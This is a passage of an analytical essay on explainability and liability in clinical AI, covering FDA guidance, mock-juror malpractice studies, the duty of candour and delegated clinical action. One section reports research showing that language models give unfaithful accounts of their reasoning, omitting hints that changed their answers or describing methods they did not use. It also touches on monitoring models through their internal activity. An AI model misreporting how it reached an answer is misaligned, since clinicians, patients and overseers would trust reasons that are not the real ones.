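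In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large errors. This is reason to doubt another of the test's assumptions, that people who can check advice will rely on it less.

Under the exemption, explanation can also take the place of testing by a regulator. The FDA recommends that makers describe their clinical studies to users, but for exempt software the doctor has to judge whether those studies are good enough. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcome the revision, warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

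### What counts as a "basis"

"Basis" could mean the inputs, the evidence behind the software, the results of testing it, or the reasons for one recommendation. The FDA's guidance covers all of these to some extent. It recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe the general method and the data behind it, and report how well the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show anything that might affect the advice, such as missing data. The FDA expects an adequate plain-language explanation even if the software is complex or proprietary.

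One example in the guidance shows a level of detail that meets the fourth criterion. The program in this example lists treatments for kidney failure by applying clinical guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports any missing information. A doctor can read the guidelines, check the match and disagree with either.

The other program recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and give users a summary of its performance. It fails because doctors cannot tell which information it considers, whether the results would apply to their own patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Validation alone is therefore not enough for the FDA, though it was most of what Duke's doctors had.

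The guidance does not exclude black-box models. It accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of a program's general approach, so the mammogram program's maker might try to qualify by disclosing the inputs and test data and adding a list of SHAP scores. But the FDA sets no test for whether such a list accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It suggests usability testing for some developers, but this would show only whether doctors can follow the explanation, not whether it is true.

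Even with accurate scores, a doctor could review only part of the software's basis. Suppose the list puts breast density and age at the top. The doctor can confirm both in the record and knows that both matter, but cannot check whether the model was right to combine them into a recommendation for an extra scan. The doctor can then either rely on the software because of its test results or assess the patient from scratch. A new assessment leads to an independent decision that the doctor can justify, but it is not a review of the software's basis. For a complex model, full independent review is probably impossible unless the model is also interpretable.

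### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

If a doctor's own judgement is wrong, the patient may sue, and in the United States a jury of laypeople often decides whether the doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects such judgements of negligence. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

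The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. In the brain case, these shares sided with the patient:

| Information about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "all clear" results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and ten show bleeding, the rate is 1%. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. This explanation does not quite account for the fall from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist and the AI agreed in those versions. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed, this one must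 have been hard to see.

Error rates may be especially important when the AI found the problem, because lawsuits make it seem right more often than it is. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 20 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one true alarm will be sued only over the true one. Unless somebody tells the jurors how many alarms are false, they will know only that the doctor dismissed a correct one.

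### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 members of the same team reported a second experiment in Nature Health, detailed in a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, that the radiologist had seen no bleeding, and that the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

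The second figure is close to the result without AI in the first experiment, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment cannot show whether jurors were impressed by the extra reading or by the radiologist having formed a view before seeing the AI's.

The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect its radiologists in court, whether or not the practice improves their accuracy. Double reading also takes more of the radiologist's time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes another drawback in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiologists have a strong incentive to agree with the AI, and patients then go through unnecessary scans and tests.

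### The effect of AI backing on the same treatment

Following an AI's treatment recommendation could also protect a doctor from liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of these doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

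Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Dose received | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
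| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated the non-standard dose as significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German laypeople's ratings of that dose did not differ significantly with the AI's recommendation.

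Legal scholars had feared that doctors would reject useful but unusual AI advice because departing from standard care could expose them to lawsuits. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law need not discourage doctors from accepting such advice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Rejecting a recommendation for standard care was riskier, but a doctor who does so departs from both the AI's advice and normal practice.

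All three experiments used short written cases, without the opposing experts and jury deliberation of a trial. None varied whether the AI's advice came with an explanation, so they do not show whether jurors would excuse a doctor who overrode a system because it gave no reasons. They suggest, however, that a doctor who follows the AI is safer in court than one who overrides it and is wrong. The Cures Act exemption depends on doctors using their own judgement, but fear of a lawsuit could discourage them from doing so, much as monthly discussions of overrides discouraged the Allegheny screeners from overriding their tool.

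### The doctor as crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

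Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) similarly warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that companies which add a clinician as the final check on an AI's decisions may turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who absorb liability for choices that developers and managers made earlier. In their project at the University of York, experienced clinicians held mock consultations with actors playing patients, using simulated AI tools that ranged from presenting information to recommending a course of action. The clinicians had to decide whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin, or whether to advise a caesarean section. Clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

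That agreement is evidence only of what people expect, and courts may decide differently. Other doctors are less certain. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some expected to be blamed themselves, while others thought the blame might fall on their institution or the developer. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) notes that doctors can be liable for negligently following bad advice, and that if AI becomes part of standard care, they may also be liable for ignoring good advice. An opaque system makes it harder for them to tell good advice from bad.

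Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe what looks like the opposite problem. In their example, if the breast cancer treatment network that Zeiser criticised contributes to a harmful treatment, people could hold the doctor, the head of department, the hospital or the developer responsible. With so many candidates, each may leave the problem to the others, as bystanders at an accident sometimes do. Bleher and Braun argue that a gap in responsibility arises when organisations manage this spread of responsibility badly, and that it is not inevitable.

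Both problems can occur with the same system at different times. Before anyone is harmed, the developer may assume that doctors will catch errors, the hospital may assume that the developer has tested for them, and the doctor may assume that both have done their jobs. After a patient is harmed, blame may fall on the doctor, who is recorded as making the decision. A hospital could reduce both risks by deciding in advance who checks the system's performance, who can switch it off and who pays if it fails.

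### The case for keeping the doctor responsible

There are good reasons to leave responsibility with the doctor. Patients know whom to question, and can seek redress without first working out whether the fault lay in the code, the training data or the hospital's settings. Doctors who know they will answer for the result also have a reason to examine the patient instead of accepting the software's score. If they could blame a vendor, they might check less, as Matschak and colleagues suspected of people judging car prices.

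Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, defends a version of this view, arguing that the clinician should remain the legally accountable decision-maker even when an AI performs better on average. A system can improve overall results while harming a minority of patients, and a doctor who must exercise judgement may notice that a particular patient is one of them. Berz would base legal responsibility in AI-assisted care on explainability and institutional validation as well as the system's statistical performance.

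This argument is strongest when the doctor can check the AI's advice. Liability encourages a radiologist to look at the scan again, but it doesn't help them inspect a model whose reasons nobody can see. When the doctor can't check any further, extra liability mostly encourages agreeing with the AI or ordering unnecessary tests.

The doctor can remain responsible to the patient without bearing the whole cost. A hospital could compensate the patient and then recover money from the vendor. Berz notes that courts may draw adverse inferences when opacity leaves a gap in the evidence, particularly if a party failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. A vendor that could reveal how its system had reached an output but refused would then risk the court inferring that the information would have hurt its case.

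Vendors may respond by controlling the evidence. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis, Chan (2026) argues that developers can design both the recommendations and the records on which future liability depends. For instance, software might log that a doctor clicked past a warning, but not that it showed the same warning for nearly every patient.

### What a doctor can tell the patient

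Doctors owe patients more than legal accountability after an error. In England, the statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to apologise to the patient after a serious safety incident and give a truthful account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, ask whether providers can meet this duty when a black-box model contributed to the harm.

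In their invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff delay her review by a senior doctor and see patients with higher scores first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. Investigators find that she takes beta-blockers, which had kept her heart rate down, and that the model relied heavily on heart rate. They cannot find out why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

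Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish the opacity of software from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often don't know why a patient got worse, but others can question them about what they saw and thought. It may be impossible to examine an opaque system's reasoning in the same way. Ibrahim and Hudson think a meaningful explanation must include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's known error rates for similar patients. They would require this of high-risk systems, such as those for emergency triage, but would let a program that predicts missed appointments remain opaque.

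They accept Alex John London's argument that an opaque model might save more lives than an interpretable one, but reply that medicine also depends on accountability and trust. Their reply does not settle how many additional deaths would be acceptable in exchange for better explanations. Their argument is philosophical and legal, based on one imaginary case, and they did not ask patients what they would want to know.

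The doctor in their case could still honestly explain that the hospital used software to help decide whom to see first, that the software rated the patient's risk as low, and that staff delayed her review because of that rating. The doctor could add that her medication probably hid one of the signs the software relied on, that the hospital does not know why the software gave her confusion so little weight, and that the hospital is sorry. This account could well satisfy the duty of candour, which requires the known facts, not certainty.

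A doctor who filled the gap with a post hoc explanation could be less honest as a result. SHAP or LIME might produce a plausible list of factors, but Ibrahim and Hudson acknowledge that the list could misrepresent how the model works. If the doctor presented it as the reason for the low score, they might unknowingly mislead the patient. To avoid this, the doctor would have to say that the list was an estimate.

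The doctor would find it harder to explain why staff accepted the low score for a patient who was confused, and an explanation of the model would not answer that question. If a doctor had examined her and recorded why sepsis seemed unlikely, the hospital could give her those reasons, even if they turned out to be mistaken. If staff had relied on the score alone, the hospital would have to tell her that nobody had made a separate judgement about her.

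Some of the missing explanation could also be recovered. The vendor's refusal stems partly from the model's complexity and partly from secrecy, which a contract or a law can overcome. Ibrahim and Hudson want the law to require vendors to provide the tools for an investigation after harm. With a saved copy of the model and the patient's data, investigators could rerun the case with a faster heart rate and see whether the score changed. That would not reveal the model's full reasoning, but it would give the hospital a tested answer about the beta-blockers instead of a probable one.

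## The skin-diagnosis study: language models that state their own reasons

A doctor who passes on a list of SHAP factors may mislead a patient without knowing it. A language model can go beyond such a list and explain any output, right or wrong, in fluent medical English. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect laypeople and doctors judging photographs of skin. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

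### Moles, melanomas and four kinds of explanation

The first experiment had 623 participants without medical training. Each saw 12 photographs, six of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and six of harmless moles, and judged every photograph both with and without an AI's diagnosis. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support it.

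With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points.

| Explanation | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. People who saw them did better overall only because the AI was usually right. If these effects held for a less accurate model, people would do better without written reasons once its accuracy fell below about 58%. The extra harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the groups were not.

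### Why the written reasons persuaded laypeople

In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. In its explanation, GPT-4V cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign. The mole was somewhat uneven, so a layperson who looked again would have seen the mismatch. GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often it cited real warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

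Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it supplies an interpretation. Viewers of a heatmap have to decide what is wrong with the highlighted area, and viewers of similar photographs have to compare them one by one. A paragraph connects the features to a conclusion, and a phrase like "irregular border" can change how someone sees an ambiguous edge.

Laypeople were also poor judges of the written reasons. The advantage of written reasons over heatmaps and over similar photographs was clearest when dermatologists had rated the explanations as low quality. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because a layperson can check a precise claim against the photograph, while a vague one fits almost any mole. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also made people's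 confidence a worse guide to whether their answer was correct.

### Did the doctors resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions, which were right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had little effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

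Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors test an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form a belief. This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Wrong advice could change many of their answers from one mistake to another without changing their accuracy.

The researchers partly dealt with this problem by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But the study's measure of deference has a similar weakness, because it counts anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferring. That would include a doctor who ignored the AI and got the hardest photographs wrong.

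The doctors were also less resistant when they saw the AI's answer first. Among those who read the written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher in that order than when they had to answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect of fluent explanations as fading sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

Written reasons did not improve the doctors' accuracy more than a plain prediction did. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with written reasons, a difference that may be due to chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons, perhaps because they were wary of the text and thought harder. They all worked from a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination, so the experiment cannot show how they would respond in a clinic.

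### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. If a user asks why it gave a diagnosis, it continues from text that includes the diagnosis and produces reasons that fit. It can do this without consulting a record of how it reached the answer, whereas MYCIN consulted such a record when a doctor typed WHY. GPT-4V was even further removed from the reasoning behind the diagnosis, because it was explaining another model's output.

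In 2025, Anthropic researchers showed the difference between justifying an answer and faithfully explaining it by examining how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of components estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That is a good justification of the answer 95, since anyone can follow and check the steps, but it is not a faithful explanation of how the model reached it.

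Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are a more complicated case. Each new word depends on the earlier ones, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text. The steps may be how the model reaches its answer, part of how it does so, or a commentary on a conclusion it would have reached without them.

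### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Researchers can test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the model admits to it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If the model switched to A, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful account would mention it. The score is roughly:

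faithfulness = switched answers where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so abbreviation alone doesn't explain the omissions. The models were also less faithful on harder questions.

A hospital could run the same test on a diagnostic model by submitting a case with and without the note "referring doctor suspects lupus". It would then check whether the diagnosis changes and whether the model's reasons mention the note. If the diagnosis changes but the reasons cite only the patient's rash, a doctor reading them would mistake the model's agreement with the referring doctor for independent support.

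The test can catch only influences that somebody thought to plant, so a model could mention every hint and still leave out what drove its answer in an ordinary case. The test may also exaggerate how much models leave out, because a hint that gives the answer away needs no reasoning to use and is easy to omit. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2025 that when hints were too complicated to use without working through them, models almost always showed that work in their reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative when a model can't solve a problem without it. Many diagnoses probably don't require it, because a model can recognise a familiar pattern of symptoms in one step.

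### When the advice contains planted errors

Early trials suggested that doctors ignore language models too often. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained more from a system designed to discuss the case with them.

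These trials could not measure overreliance well because the model made so few mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and for half of the physicians they deliberately inserted errors into three of the recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 points.

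The study compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working unaided, so the comparison overstates the harm of bad advice relative to no advice. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that medical training is enough protection against bad advice, or that adding a course on AI would make it enough.

None of this separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues separated the two in *AI Transparency Paradox*, in which 257 paid medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time.

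*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and visual explanations in a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a heatmap to the text reduced it. A reader who is told there is fluid at the base of the left lung but sees a different area highlighted has reason to doubt the text.

### When the system is more accurate than its user

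All these experiments rest on the assumption that the user could have caught the AI's wrong answers. That assumption becomes less realistic as the systems improve. In October 2026, Science published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in simulated consultations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it solved 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

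*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate language model that held the case file revealed only what they requested. If they ordered a test that wasn't in the original case, this model made up a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic.

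MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests to tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. They debate until they agree to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

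A doctor can read the record of the debate, and its orders and results are reliable because the system had no other way to get that information. The arguments are less trustworthy because they are generated text, and one model plays all five characters, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent opinions. A model that had memorized a published case could also name the disease immediately and write plausible reasoning to support it. Partly to guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases as a separate test, many of them published after the models' training data ended.

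### Justifying the conclusion, or only the reliance

Suppose a doctor disagrees with the system on one of these difficult cases. If their errors were independent, the system would be right in about 76% of these disagreements, the doctor in 9%, and neither in the rest. Unlike Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, this doctor knows that the system is more likely to be right, and overriding it without a specific reason would be hard to defend.

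The doctor can defend the choice to rely on the system. "It is right far more often than I am in cases like yours" is a respectable reason, and patients accept something similar when a general practitioner follows a specialist's advice. But that reason would support any diagnosis the system produced, so it does not show why this patient has this disease. The doctor also needs evidence that the system is more accurate in cases like the patient's. Microsoft tested its system on simulated cases against individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and did not measure whether patients did better. In a planned study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

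Often the doctor can do better than this, because confirming a diagnosis is easier than finding one. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model that had read the records suggested that the cause might be the patient's lupus, which can inflame the heart, and it was correct. A doctor given this suggestion can look up the history, examine the heart and then justify the diagnosis without mentioning the AI, just as a radiologist can confirm a shadow that a heatmap highlighted.

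This works only if a decisive test exists and there is time to run it. If the patient may die before the result arrives, or if the diagnosis depends on weighing many ambiguous findings, the doctor has only the system's track record to go on. The more the system's judgement exceeds the doctor's, the less the doctor's own assessment of the findings adds.

A doctor who confirms the diagnosis also hasn't necessarily made every value judgement behind it. Nori and colleagues could set their system to save money or to maximise accuracy. One setting solved 79.9% of cases at an estimated $2,397 each, and another solved 85.5% at $7,184. The second cost about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis, and whoever chooses the setting decides whether that is worth paying. A doctor who receives only the final diagnosis may not know that anyone made this choice, which is another instance of Zeiser's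 attributability gap.

### Reading reasons from inside the model

Researchers can try to bypass a model's own account, which may be unfaithful, by examining the network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components called features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced the others and the final answer. The addition example came from this work.

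They also gave the model a medical case in which a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had pain in her upper abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The text never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model named a different symptom that fitted another diagnosis.

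This last step provides evidence that the explanation is more than plausible, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the supposed reason. A doctor who learned that pre-eclampsia was behind the model's answer could also test for it. But the replacement components only approximate the original network, as LIME's formula approximates a black-box model. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

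In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team was finding it easier to translate the networks' internal activity into ordinary text, and the company already used tools that did this in monitoring its models. The team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

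To a doctor, a translation of this kind would look much like the explanations that misled laypeople in the skin study. It would be a fluent paragraph about the patient, and the doctor could not judge its accuracy from its fluency. Someone would have to test the translations, for instance by suppressing the activity they describe and checking whether the output changes. A hospital could not do this for each patient, so the doctor would be relying on the track records of both the translator and the diagnostic system.

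### From advice to action

So far the doctor still makes the final decision, even if only by accepting the system's answer. Some clinical systems now also prepare orders, write to patients and start multi-step treatment processes. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for these systems in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in November. The examples below, about a patient with high blood pressure, are invented.

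| Level | Example | Who authorises the action |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the patient's recent readings | The doctor decides and acts |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a higher dose | The doctor decides and acts |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription | The doctor approves it before release |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within fixed limits | Nobody approves the individual change |
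| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over time and adapts its plan | Nobody approves the individual changes |

The levels apply to a particular task and action, not to a whole product, so one system could be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for repeat prescriptions. A2 is the last level at which a person authorises each case. From A3 onward, the software no longer counts as decision support, because no person formally decides about the individual patient.

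A2 may be the harder level to maintain in practice. Liu and Liu require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor with 40 prepared prescriptions to approve before lunch can make each approval explicit and specific to the case with a click. But whether it is informed depends on what the doctor has read and understood, which the record of clicks does not show. If the doctor approves all 40 without reading them, the system is in practice working at A3, while the doctor remains answerable as if it were at A2.

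At A3 the hospital has to justify the delegation instead. Liu and Liu want the hospital to record what the system may do and under what conditions, and to link that authority to evidence from the place where the system is used. Staff should be able to withhold, downgrade or suspend the system's actions when those conditions fail. In a separate proposal for clinical AI, Ko (2026) calls for constraints on generative systems that write to patients' records or act autonomously. Liu and Liu say independent researchers still need to test whether people would classify systems consistently and how the scheme would affect patient care. They also treat greater autonomy as optional and say A1 or A2 may remain appropriate.

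Suppose an A3 system, acting within the limits set for it, raises a patient's dose, and she faints and breaks a hip. No doctor can give her the reasons for the change, because no doctor considered it. The hospital can tell her who set the limits, what evidence they had and who was supposed to be monitoring the system, if it recorded this before the system began to act.
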